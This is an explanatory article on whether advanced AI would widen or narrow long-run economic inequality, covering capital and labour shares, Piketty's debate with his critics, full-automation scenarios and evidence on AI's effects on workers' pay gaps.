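# Would advanced AI reduce or entrench long-run economic inequality?

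## What the question asks and who owns capital today

Economic inequality is the uneven distribution of income and wealth among people. Most households in rich countries live mainly on wages, so their place in the distribution depends on how much their work pays. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken that link. If machines come to do most paid work, income that now goes to workers would go instead to the owners of the machines, the buildings that house them and the companies that design them.

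People often confuse three questions about AI and inequality. The first is whether AI raises or lowers inequality in the long run, meaning the decades and generations after machines have taken over most work. The second is whether it would help if AI moved wealth from existing capital holders (the people and institutions that own shares, buildings, equipment and land today) to AI developers (the companies that build the most capable systems, with their founders and staff). The third is how such a move would affect the distribution of power. The answers can differ. New fortunes might replace old ones while everyone else's position stayed the same, or taxes and transfers might keep incomes fairly even while a handful of owners still decided what the machines do.

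### Income, wealth and how to measure their spread

Income is what a person receives over a year in wages, interest, dividends, rent and profit. Wealth, or net worth, is the value of what a person owns on a given day, minus what they owe. A newly qualified surgeon with large student loans can have a high income and negative wealth. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts the proportion of Americans with zero or negative wealth at about 25%.

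The essay uses "capital" to mean everything productive other than labour, from a barber's scissors to factory equipment. This includes houses, which provide shelter year after year. National income is divided between the capital share, which goes to owners of assets, and the labour share, which goes to workers. In developed countries, the capital share has historically ranged from 20% to 40%. Trammell and Patel note that it has recently reached 44% in the American nonfarm business sector, though it is lower and more stable in the economy as a whole.

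Labor and capital income can be hard to separate. Someone who owns and runs a chain of car dealerships earns both a salary and a return on property, and statisticians have to estimate how much of the income is each. *The gap between the rich and the very, very rich*, a Wall Street Journal analysis published in Mint, cites work by the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on the wealthiest 0.1% of Americans. Some 37% of that group earn most of their income from businesses, 26% from capital gains, and only 10% from wages and salaries.

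Two measures of inequality recur throughout this subject. A top share is the percentage of all income or wealth that the richest group, such as the top 1%, receives or holds. The Gini coefficient covers the whole population. It is the average gap in income or wealth between every possible pair of people, divided by twice the mean. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person in a large population has everything. Both measures are relative, so they can worsen while the poor grow richer in absolute terms. A full account of AI's effects would also have to track living standards.

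Neither the Gini coefficient nor the top share depends on who the rich are. In a hypothetical village of ten people and 100 coins, Ada has 91 coins and the other nine people have one each, so the Gini is 0.81. A year later, Ada and Ben have swapped places. Wealth turnover, the rate at which new people replace those at the top, is very high, but wealth concentration, the unevenness at a single moment, is unchanged, with a Gini of 0.81 and a top share of 91%. If Ben had instead only drawn level with Ada, so that they held 46 coins each and the other eight people still had one each, the Gini would be 0.72 and the top share would be 46%. Much of the argument about AI fortunes depends on whether they will merely replace old fortunes, as in the first case, or make wealth less concentrated, as in the second.

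### From ownership to income

A simple identity connects ownership to inequality of income. For any group of people:

**group's share of income = (capital share × group's share of capital income) + (labour share × group's share of pay)**

This calculation is simple accounting and assumes no theory of how economies work. National income consists of capital income and pay, and a group's share of national income is the average of its shares of the two, weighted by their size. Suppose, for illustration, that the top tenth of a country receives 90% of all capital income and 35% of all pay. The table holds those two figures fixed and changes only capital's share of national income.

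| Capital share | Top tenth's income from capital (% of national income) | Top tenth's income from pay (% of national income) | Top tenth's share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | 28 | 46% |
| 40% | 36 | 21 | 57% |
| 90% | 81 | 3.5 | about 85% |
| 100% | 90 | 0 | 90% |

Each extra percentage point of capital share adds 0.55 points to the top tenth's share of income, because the top tenth receives 90% of capital income but only 35% of pay. If capital income were spread exactly as pay is, a rising capital share would not change the distribution of income, so automation threatens equality only when capital ownership is concentrated.

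AI can therefore affect income inequality through the capital share, the division of capital income and the division of pay. Whether automation raises the capital share depends on how easily machines replace workers. Trammell and Patel disagree with the French economist Thomas Piketty about how easily this happened in the past, but agree with him about the future. A transfer of wealth from existing capital holders to AI developers would change the top tenth's 90% share of capital income only if some of the wealth moved between the top tenth and the rest. If the gainers and losers all belong to the top tenth, that share and everything computed from it stay the same.

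Trammell and Patel argue that if capital's share of national income were low, concentrated ownership of capital would add little to income inequality but would still bring a worrying concentration of political and military power. They point out that two private firms grow 60% to 80% of America's carrots without doing much to income inequality, because carrots are a tiny part of national income. But the owners of capital direct much more than a carrot grower does, so their ownership would still give them power.

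### Who owns American wealth now

The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, a quarterly series that begins in 1989, are the fullest current record of American wealth. In the latest figures, the top 1% of households hold 32.5% of household wealth, the highest share on record, and the bottom half hold 2.3% (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The top 1% held 22.5% in 1990 and 31.9% at the end of 2025, when the group was about 1.4 million households with at least $12 million each (CT Mirror, 2026). Academic estimates that reach further back suggest that the richest Americans last held so large a share in the mid-1940s (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, *Rich Americans had a good 2025. Everyone else fell behind*).

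Wealth is also concentrated within the top 1%. The richest 0.1%, roughly 137,000 households, hold about 15% of the national total of nearly $186 trillion, which is close to half of what the whole top 1% own. Their average wealth is more than $200 million, according to Mint, compared with about $63,000 for a household in the bottom half. The bottom half's wealth has grown faster in percentage terms since the end of 2019 than any other group's, because of rising house prices and pandemic relief, but it started from so little that its share of the total has barely risen.

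AI developers have only begun to appear in these totals. After Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in late 2026, the investor Steven Rattner calculated that its roughly 5,300 founders and employees held $433 billion in company equity. Common Dreams reports that he compared this with the $432 billion held by the 45 million least wealthy US households combined. The $433 billion is still well under one hundredth of the wealth of the top 1%.

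The Fed estimates the quarterly shares by dividing national totals for each kind of asset and debt among groups, using the Survey of Consumer Finances, which interviews a representative sample of households every three years. It interpolates between surveys and forecasts beyond the latest one, as its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains. The Fed issued the mid-2026 estimates before it published the results of its 2025 survey in October 2026, so those estimates probably still project forward from the 2022 survey and may shift when the Fed adds the new data. A revision of a percentage point or so would not change the overall pattern of ownership.

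What people own matters as much as how much they own, because AI will not raise the earnings of every asset equally. Shares made up a record 34% of household assets in the second quarter of 2026, while real estate fell to a record low of 32.4%, from close to 50% in the mid-2000s. Nearly two-thirds of households own their homes. But the richest tenth own more than 87% of equities, according to McGeever's Reuters column *ROI-Move over real estate, Wall St now drives US spending*. Moritz Kuhn, a University of Mannheim economist quoted in The Straits Times, says "inequality has become a race between the housing market and the stock market".

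The top share is higher in measures that focus more closely on company ownership. The richest 1% hold 32.5% of all wealth. They hold 36.5% of financial assets, up from 35.1% a year earlier, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2026). They hold 50.9% of corporate shares and mutual funds, while the bottom half own 0.6%. The last two figures come from Market Realist's *Felix Nikolas Prehn*, a promotional article about a researcher, but his source is the Fed's own series, and McGeever also puts the top 1%'s share above half.

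Trammell and Patel give a slightly different split for publicly traded stock in 2023:

- the richest 1% owned 54%
- the next 9% owned 39%
- the next 40% owned 6%
- the bottom half owned 1%

Even if the households within each of those groups held equal amounts of stock, the Gini coefficient for stock ownership would be 0.9, and the authors think the true figure is well above that. The figures of 54% for 2023 and 50.9% for 2026 measure different things, so they don't show a decline. The Fed's category of corporate equities also covers privately held corporations, according to a notice on the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* page.

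Income is much less concentrated than wealth. The 2025 survey found income gains broad enough to reduce income inequality slightly, according to Rugaber's (2026) Associated Press report, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*. Median income rose 7% between 2022 and 2025, after inflation, to $82,200. Median net worth rose only 2%, to $215,900, and the gap between the top and bottom widened. According to Money Talks News' *Americans’ Wealth and Income Are Up, but Credit Card Debt Is Too*, the typical net worth of the bottom quarter of households fell from $3,800 to $1,700, while that of the top tenth rose from about $4.15 million to about $4.94 million.

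Part of the explanation is accounting. When share prices rise, shareholders become wealthier at once, but the gain does not enter their income until they sell, and national income excludes capital gains. A few years of booming markets can therefore widen the gap in wealth while the gap in income narrows. The income-share identity covers only profits, rent, interest and dividends, so it will not capture the rise in shareholders' wealth early in an AI boom, when investors bid up share prices in expectation of future profits.

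Some of the spread in wealth also reflects age. Households headed by someone 75 or older had a median net worth of $504,000 in 2025, against $33,000 for those headed by someone under 35, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*. Many young people will move up as they save from their wages. This ordinary turnover doesn't show up in a snapshot of wealth, and it depends on people having wages to save.

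Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The wealth figure is less certain. Their essay originally gave 0.83, from a 2023 UBS report that has since gone offline, and Trammell replaced it because he suspected an error. With either figure, wealth is far more unequal than income, a pattern Piketty's historical work found in every time and place on record. The US is more unequal than other developed countries, but its income Gini is well below the highest that Trammell and Patel found for any country in any year, South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

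If machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute, without human work (full automation), the capital share could approach one. Total income would then be divided the way capital income is. If every dollar of American wealth earned the same return, the richest 1% would receive 32.5% of all income, and the income Gini would rise to about 0.75, well above South Africa's. If the returns went only to corporate shares and mutual funds, the richest 1% would receive 50.9%. Trammell and Patel expect something closer to the second case, because the poorer half of Americans keep about half their wealth in housing, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. Both calculations hold ownership at its 2026 distribution and leave out taxes and transfers.

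## How automation shifts income from workers to owners

The capital share rises when owners' income grows faster than total pay. This can happen because owners accumulate more of the existing kinds of machines, or because engineers invent machines that do work only people could do before. Thomas Piketty's well-known account of inequality focuses on accumulation. Most economists rejected it as an explanation of the past because workers were hard to replace with machines, but AI may change that.

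### Piketty's spiral

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a major war destroys large fortunes. Rich families save a larger part of their income than poor ones. They also earn higher returns, because they can pay for better managers and have access to more kinds of investment. Piketty found that among American university endowments, the largest earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010.

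Piketty and Zucman (2014) find that, in a wide range of models, wealth and inheritance become more concentrated in the long run when there is a larger gap between *r*, the after-tax return on wealth, and *g*, the growth rate of the economy. If a family earns 5% after tax on its wealth and reinvests all of it while the economy grows at 2%, its wealth doubles relative to national income about every 24 years. In a later article quoted by the Lowy Institute, Piketty says the popular version of his argument, that inequality must rise because *r* exceeds *g*, is a simplification.

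Concentrated wealth adds little to income inequality when the capital share is low, so Piketty's account depends on that share holding steady or rising as capital accumulates. He expected capital to accumulate as growth slowed, because in his model the long-run ratio of wealth to income equals the saving rate divided by the growth rate. If an economy saved 10% of its income, its wealth would equal five years of income at 2% annual growth and ten years at 1%. Krusell and Smith (2014), in *Is Piketty's “Second Law of Capitalism” Fundamental?*, doubt the formula's assumption that people would keep saving the same fraction of their income, after replacing worn-out capital, even as growth fell towards zero. Replacement costs rise with the capital stock, so households would eventually have to set aside nearly everything the economy produced.

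Other critics accepted that capital might accumulate, but doubted that owners would earn more from it. An extra delivery van is worth little to a firm with no spare driver. As firms buy more equipment per worker, each additional machine brings in less income and each worker earns more. If the return on capital falls fast enough, owners as a group receive less income even though they own more capital.

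### How the elasticity sets the capital share

How fast the return falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2. If they use only 5% more, σ is 0.5. Economists usually put σ into a model through the constant-elasticity production function:

**Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × (E × L)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

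Here Y is output, K is capital, L is hours of work, E is the efficiency of an hour of work, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. The exponent ρ is positive if σ is above one and negative if σ is below one. As σ approaches one, ρ approaches zero and the function becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, in which the capital share is constant.

Suppose that competition makes firms pay for each unit of capital what one more unit would add to output. Differentiating with respect to K gives this amount as a × (Y/K)^(1−ρ). Multiplying by K and dividing by Y gives the capital share, a × (K/Y)^ρ. The same steps give the labour share, (1 − a) × (E × L/Y)^ρ. When one share is divided by the other, Y cancels out:

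**capital income ÷ labour income = a/(1 − a) × (K ÷ (E × L))^ρ**

An economy with a capital share of 40% has a ratio of 0.67. Suppose capital per worker rises tenfold while E stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio falls to a tenth of its old value, 0.067, and the capital share drops to about 6%. At an elasticity of 1, ρ is zero and nothing changes. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, so the ratio rises by a factor of √10 to 2.1, and the capital share reaches 68%. The same function gives the other effects of the tenfold rise:

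| Elasticity | Output | Return on each unit of capital | Wage | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times as high | falls 98% | 2.4 times as high | 6% |
| 1 | 2.5 times as high | falls 75% | 2.5 times as high | 40% |
| 2 | 3.5 times as high | falls 41% | 1.9 times as high | 68% |

Wages rise in every row, so in this model accumulation alone never makes workers poorer. How much owners gain or lose depends on the elasticity. When they own ten times as much capital, their total income falls by three-quarters at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises almost sixfold at 2.

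The example holds the efficiency of labour, E, fixed. If E also rose tenfold, K ÷ (E × L) would not change and the capital share would stay at 40% whatever the elasticity. The standard explanation of why the share stayed fairly steady for so long, even though capital per worker grew enormously, is that technology made workers more productive at about the same pace.

### Why most economists think Piketty was wrong about the past

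Piketty estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at between 1.3 and 1.6, but most estimates are lower. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017, and put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy at 0.45 to 0.87. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Their average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after correcting for weak methods and for publication bias, the tendency for some results to be published more readily than others.

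Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in American manufacturing, starting with individual factories. They compared factories in places with different wages, using local climate, among other things, to isolate wage differences unrelated to the factories' technology. They found an elasticity of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 within a factory. When wages rise, customers also move towards factories that use more machinery, because those factories' costs rise less. This brings the elasticity for manufacturing as a whole to between 0.5 and 0.7.

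These figures are before depreciation, the value that capital loses each year through wear and obsolescence. Owners grow richer only from what is left after replacing that lost value. Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, pointed out that standard elasticity estimates fall well below Piketty's when converted to net terms. The net elasticity equals the gross elasticity multiplied by capital's share of net income and divided by its share of gross income. Suppose capital receives 40% of gross output and depreciation is 15 points of that. Capital's net share is then 25/85, or 29%, and a gross elasticity of 1.3 becomes a net elasticity of about 0.96. The economist Lawrence Summers, quoted in Bruegel's *The Piketty theory controversy*, wrote that he knew of no study with a net elasticity above one.

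Trammell and Patel give two more reasons, from the history of technology, to think that machines have not been good substitutes for workers so far. First, inventors have mostly tried to save labour. If machines were already good substitutes, inventors would have concentrated on improving machines, because a country with 100 workers and 1,000 equivalent robots would gain ten times as much from improving its robots by 1% as from improving its workers by 1%. Second, growth in the richest countries has been roughly steady. If machines were good substitutes, capital could have driven growth by itself, and each new technology would have raised the growth rate permanently.

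Piketty's main evidence that capital and labour are substitutes was that capital's share of income in Britain and France dipped in the middle of the 20th century, when both countries had less capital relative to output than before or since. If capital and labour were complements, capital's share should have risen. Trammell and Patel offer several other explanations for the dip, including strict regulation of capital at the time. They also cite Rognlie's finding that the pattern reverses when housing is excluded and the data are adjusted for depreciation and the price of capital goods. In a later paper on large developed countries, Rognlie (2016) found that the long-term rise in capital's net share came entirely from housing. Outside housing, the recent rise only reversed an earlier fall.

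Some evidence supports Piketty. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated an elasticity of 1.25 from differences between countries in the price of capital goods. They also showed that if a new technology makes capital cheaper, the gross and net elasticities are on the same side of one, according to Equitable Growth's *Thomas Piketty, depreciation and the elasticity of substitution*. This weakens Rognlie's conversion in the kind of case AI presents. But Gechert and colleagues list the use of differences between countries among the reasons published estimates are too high.

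In a reply that appears in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, Piketty wrote that he does not believe in the basic neoclassical model, which these estimates assume. He thinks weaker unions and globalisation are more plausible causes of a rising capital share. If he is right, the rise would not follow from accumulation. *The Piketty Transition*, a Cleveland Fed working paper, reports simulations in which inequality explodes only when the elasticity is very close to the highest value compatible with steady growth.

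All of these estimates describe existing machines, and a change in technology can lower the labour share even when the elasticity is below one. Oberfield and Raval calculate that technological changes that favoured capital over labour took 20 percentage points off the labour share in American manufacturing between 1970 and 2010. Labour also became more expensive relative to capital, which raises the labour share when the elasticity is below one, but not by enough to make up the loss. They conclude that faster capital accumulation cannot explain the decline.

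### Full automation

Trammell and Patel accept that capital and labour have been complements in the past, but argue that advanced AI and robotics will make them substitutes. Their definition of full automation requires abundant capital as well as machines that can replace human work. Some jobs could survive, since people might still pay to watch human athletes, for example. But automation would count as full only if customers found the machine-made alternatives close enough that they did not shift their spending towards human work as machines became plentiful.

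Until that point, they think, AI could even raise the labour share. If some important goods still needed human work, AI would make everything else cheap, people would spend a larger share of their budgets on the goods that stayed scarce, and demand for labour would rise sharply. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Once labour is no longer a bottleneck, extra robots stay useful because other robots can do the work needed to support them. Capital then grows much faster than the supply of labour, and with an elasticity of substitution above one, the ratio of capital income to labour income grows without limit.

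However, the capital share could take a long time to get close to 100%. With an elasticity of 2, raising the share from 40% to 90% would require about 180 times as much capital per effective worker, and raising it to 99% would require about 22,000 times as much. If capital per effective worker grew by 10% a year, reaching 90% would take about 55 years. If it doubled every year, reaching 90% would take less than eight.

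Trammell and Patel also argue that firms would eventually build machines that fully replace workers. If the economy keeps growing and workers keep any fixed share of income, wages must rise without limit. At some wage, developing and building these machines becomes profitable, however expensive they are, and the incentive grows from then on. A government could steer research towards technologies that help workers, but it would have to counter this incentive.

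### Albrecht's reply

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will make it easy to substitute capital for labor and raise capital's share of income. But he objects to inferring that the share will reach one, which he thinks can happen only if machines substitute perfectly for people (an infinite elasticity of substitution) or capital accumulates forever.

Savers stop adding to the capital stock when the gross return no longer covers depreciation and the 3% to 5% a year that Albrecht says they want for postponing consumption. When capital substitutes easily for labor, returns fall more slowly as capital grows, but unless they stay above this threshold however large the capital stock becomes, capital's share of income settles below 100%. Albrecht thinks that the share could be 50%, 60% or 70%, and that Trammell and Patel do not discuss this middle case.

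In the middle case, using the production function above with an elasticity of 2, the capital share is inversely proportional to the return on capital. Suppose capital has a 40% share and earns 12% a year before depreciation. If savers need 3% after depreciation of 5%, they add capital until the return falls to 8%, and the capital share stops at 60%. The return would never fall below 4.8% however much capital they added, so the share would approach one only if savers needed a return of 4.8% or less before depreciation.

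Fast progress in AI also raises the return that new capital must earn for accumulation to continue without limit. Trammell and Patel themselves cite a depreciation rate of 30% a year for GPUs, the chips that run most AI, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5% to 10% for capital in general. GPUs lose value mainly because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. If capital depreciates at 30% a year and savers discount the future at 3%, new capital would have to earn more than 33% a year forever. Albrecht considers this a strong assumption for a standard growth model.

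### Which assumptions decide between them

Trammell and Patel include abundant capital in their definition of full automation, and Albrecht disputes that part. In a footnote, they recognise the condition he describes, that capital's net return will fall to zero unless capital can grow exponentially on its own after depreciation. They expect interest rates in a fully automated world to be many times higher than 5%. If a robot factory could build a copy of itself in a year, it would earn about 100% a year, well above a threshold of 33%. Much therefore depends on how quickly automated industry could reproduce itself.

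Obsolescence is a weaker argument against accumulation than it looks. If chips lose 30% of their value each year because new ones are better, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before, and about six times as much after five years. The threshold for accumulation rises only once, to 33%, while the amount a newly invested dollar can produce keeps rising. Accumulation would stop only if the value of the chips' output fell about as quickly as their price. That would happen if AI services became plentiful while something else, such as human work, land or energy, stayed scarce. The disagreement over depreciation is therefore partly a disagreement about bottlenecks.

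A shortage of land or energy would not help workers as a shortage of labour does, because rent from land goes to its owners. Trammell and Patel put the share of income from natural resources at about 5% today, and expect it to rise to 100% if robot factories and solar panels eventually fill the world. Capital would then stop accumulating, as Albrecht says it might, but the income would go to landowners.

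If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, a worker earns what it costs to have a machine do the same job. Wages therefore approach zero only if machines become very cheap, and the labour share approaches zero only if machines become very plentiful or very cheap. Albrecht also overstates the effect of perfect substitution when he writes that it would make labour worthless regardless of the amount of capital.

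The difference between their two outcomes also matters less for inequality than for economic theory. In the earlier illustration, the top tenth had 57% of all income at a capital share of 40% and 90% at a capital share of 100%. At 70%, Albrecht's middle case, it would have 73.5%, which would already be a very large increase in inequality.

### Three scenarios for the labour share

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) distinguishes machines from the thinking that directs them. Physical capital, which includes chips and robots, performs actions. Every machine needs a person or an AI program to operate it, so capital and thinking are always complements. The three scenarios differ in how well AI replaces human thinking.

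| Scenario | What AI can do | Income of AI's owners | Long-run labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Helps people, but cannot replace them in any essential task | Rises at first, then shrinks towards zero as a share | Settles above zero |
| Partial automation | Does some essential tasks alone | Same, but the rise may last longer | Settles above zero |
| Full automation | Does every essential task alone | May soar before physical capital becomes the bottleneck | Falls towards zero |

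When AI automates only some tasks, people move into the tasks it cannot do, which absorb a growing part of spending as AI becomes more abundant. The long-run labour share is the same as if AI had remained a tool, although output rises by much more. In the model, this holds however small the remaining human role is, as long as it is essential. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI can do the last few essential tasks.

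In the full automation scenario, human thinking is no longer essential, and physical capital becomes the scarce input, with a share of income that approaches 100%. The workers' share does not depend on how owners divide this income between AI software and hardware.

Growiec and colleagues assume that households will save enough to keep the capital stock growing, which Albrecht would question. But under their production function, the labour share could also fall to zero in a way he does not consider. If the stock of chips and robots stopped growing but AI programs kept getting better at using it, thinking would become abundant while machines stayed scarce, so nearly all income would go to the machines' owners. Wages would also fall towards zero, because one more human thinker would add almost nothing to output. This could happen without any capital accumulation, but AI software would have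 to keep improving without limit on a fixed amount of hardware, which is also a demanding assumption.

### Higher returns for those who already have wealth

So far, automation has raised inequality by shifting income from wages to capital, which the rich own. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2019) describes a separate channel, in which automation raises the return on wealth. This makes wealth more concentrated and widens gaps even among people who earn the same wage.

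In their model, people start life with no assets, save while they are alive and leave nothing to their children. Each generation has to rebuild its savings from nothing, so people will hold more capital only if it pays more. Albrecht's savers, by contrast, will supply any amount at a fixed return. Automation increases the demand for capital, and in the model of Moll and colleagues this raises the return permanently:

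**return on wealth − discount rate = death rate × γ × net capital share**

The discount rate measures people's impatience, and γ (gamma) measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over their lives. With a death rate of 2% a year and a γ of 2, for example, a rise in the net capital share from 25% to 50% would widen the gap between the return and the discount rate from one percentage point to two. People who live and save longer earn the higher return for more years, so the difference between their wealth and other people's grows.

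In the model, incomes among people with the same wage follow a Pareto distribution, in which a small number of people have very high incomes, and the thickness of its upper tail equals the net capital share. If capital's net share is 25%, the richest 1% of such a group receive about 3% of the group's income. At 50% they receive 10%, and at 80% they receive 40%. Moll and colleagues leave out inheritance and the possibility that the rich earn higher rates of return than others. Including these would probably make incomes more unequal.

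Higher returns also hold wages down. If savers supply capital at a fixed return, automation leads to a lot of new investment, and average wages rise in the long run. If capital instead becomes more expensive, firms invest less, and owners receive some of the productivity gain as a higher return. Wages can then stagnate or fall permanently, especially for workers whose tasks machines take over.

When Moll and colleagues applied the model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980, it accounted for about 60% of the changes in relative wages. It also produced falling real wages in the lower and middle parts of the distribution and sharply rising incomes at the top. The exercise assumes that automation caused the whole fall in the labour share, so it cannot test that assumption. Safe interest rates also fell over those decades, which seems to contradict a theory in which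 returns rise. Moll and colleagues discuss how the two can be reconciled, but the fall in rates is still a reason for caution about the size of the effect.

### The labour share now

American workers received about 65% of nonfarm business output in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts their share at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In September the bureau reported a lower figure, 52.8%, for the second quarter, but it has since revised its data back to 2021. Another revision is due on 8 December.

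Part of the other 47% goes to replacing worn-out and obsolete equipment, so owners cannot spend all of it. The nonfarm business sector accounts for only about 76% of GDP and leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and owner-occupied housing. Rognlie found that the long-term rise in capital's net share came from housing, so his figures are not directly comparable with these.

Most of the decline in US workers' share of GDP came before AI could have had much effect. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the decline to weaker unions and manufacturing moving overseas, with automation and potentially AI as more recent causes. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.1% and hourly pay 1.0% after inflation. But output per hour has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, the same as its average since 1947, so there is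 no sign yet of the faster growth that full automation should bring.

A falling labour share alone would not show which of the three scenarios was happening, because AI's owners gain at first in all of them. If the labour share recovered while AI kept improving, that would be much better evidence that human work was still a bottleneck.

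## What AI does to pay gaps while people still work

AI can also change how the remaining pay is divided among workers. In the income-share identity, this appears as a group's share of pay, which was 35% for the top tenth in the earlier illustration. Past innovations often raised the top tenth's share by favouring highly educated workers, but generative AI, which produces text, code and other content on request, might lower it.

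### The case that AI narrows pay gaps

Much of the early evidence came from call centres. In a study first published in 2023, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed customer-support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and novices and less skilled agents resolved about 30% more, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, an evidence review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The most skilled agents got no faster, and the quality of their replies fell slightly.

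In January and February 2024, Alibaba ran a randomised trial that gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 agents who had been in the job for less than a year. At the start of each customer chat, the assistant drafted a diagnosis and a solution, which agents could send, edit or ignore. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that access cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 8.2% and raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. It made no measurable difference to how often customers came back with the same problem. The weakest agents gained most. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back, apparently because the tool disrupted agents who were handling several chats at once. Part of the narrowing in the performance gap therefore came from the best agents doing worse.

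Both studies tested much weaker AI than firms use today. They also compared people in the same job, whom employers had already selected for similar abilities. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, avoided this selection by recruiting 1,174 Argentine adults outside any firm in late 2025. Participants had to answer an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

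Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a degree outscored the less educated group by 0.55 standard deviations, but with AI the gap was 0.14. The less educated group improved by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated group by 0.83. When everyone then answered questions without AI, the gap among those who had used it was 0.20.

Smaller gaps in output do not always mean smaller gaps in pay. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) try to link the two with a model of the American labour market, estimated from a survey that has followed the same people through their careers. They use language models to rate whether AI could speed up each task, take it over, or lower the skill it requires. The last effect, which they call simplification, narrows pay gaps most. It lets less skilled workers compete for jobs that used to be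 closed to them, which holds down pay in those jobs.

In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the 90–10 ratio, the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th, falls by 24%. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep much of theirs. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) also projects that low earners will gain more than high earners. In its model, when AI takes over part of a job, pay depends more on how well each worker does the remaining tasks.

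AI may also take work from the highly paid first. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) finds that about 60% of British workers at the 90th income percentile are in jobs where AI could do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. If lawyers and consultants became cheaper, everyone who pays for their services would benefit. For example, a household that spends 4% of its income on such services would save 2% of its income if their price halved. A Gini coefficient based on money incomes would not include this gain.

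### Why the gains may not reach weaker workers

AI can narrow pay gaps within a job while widening the gaps between jobs. Suppose it raises a junior lawyer's salary from $100,000 to $130,000, while a senior colleague stays at $250,000 and a caretaker at $35,000. The gap between the two lawyers shrinks, but the junior lawyer now earns 3.7 times as much as the caretaker, up from 2.9 times. Manning (2024) makes this objection to the early studies in *AI's impact on income inequality in the US*, since most of them covered fairly well-paid occupations. Althoff and Reichardt include the whole range of jobs, but their result depends on ratings of what AI will be able to simplify and on less skilled people moving into the jobs that become easier.

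Less skilled workers have also been slower to adopt AI. In a Federal Reserve survey cited in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr 2026), 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high school degree or less. When Althoff and Reichardt include adoption costs, which are highest for the least skilled, the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15%. But average wages rise by only 0.3%, so the narrowing mostly moves pay from higher earners to lower ones.

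Some people also use AI better than others. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which participants taught themselves a technical subject. Those who were good at questioning the model and checking its answers gained the most from AI, while those who were bad at this gained little or did worse. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained. In a Kenyan trial described by SIEPR, weaker entrepreneurs who received AI advice earned less than those who received none, because they followed generic suggestions that did not suit their businesses.

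Helping a worker can also be a step towards replacing them. In the experiment by Cruces and colleagues, participants who relied heavily on the assistant did well however little effort they put in, so an employer could reasonably ask what they were adding. In the model of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers for whom AI is a perfect substitute earn only what the AI costs, and their pay falls further behind everyone else's as AI improves. This would narrow the pay gap at first if these workers start out among the best paid, but widen it from the start if they are beginners or low earners.

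### Junior workers

The best evidence that AI is hurting beginners comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025.

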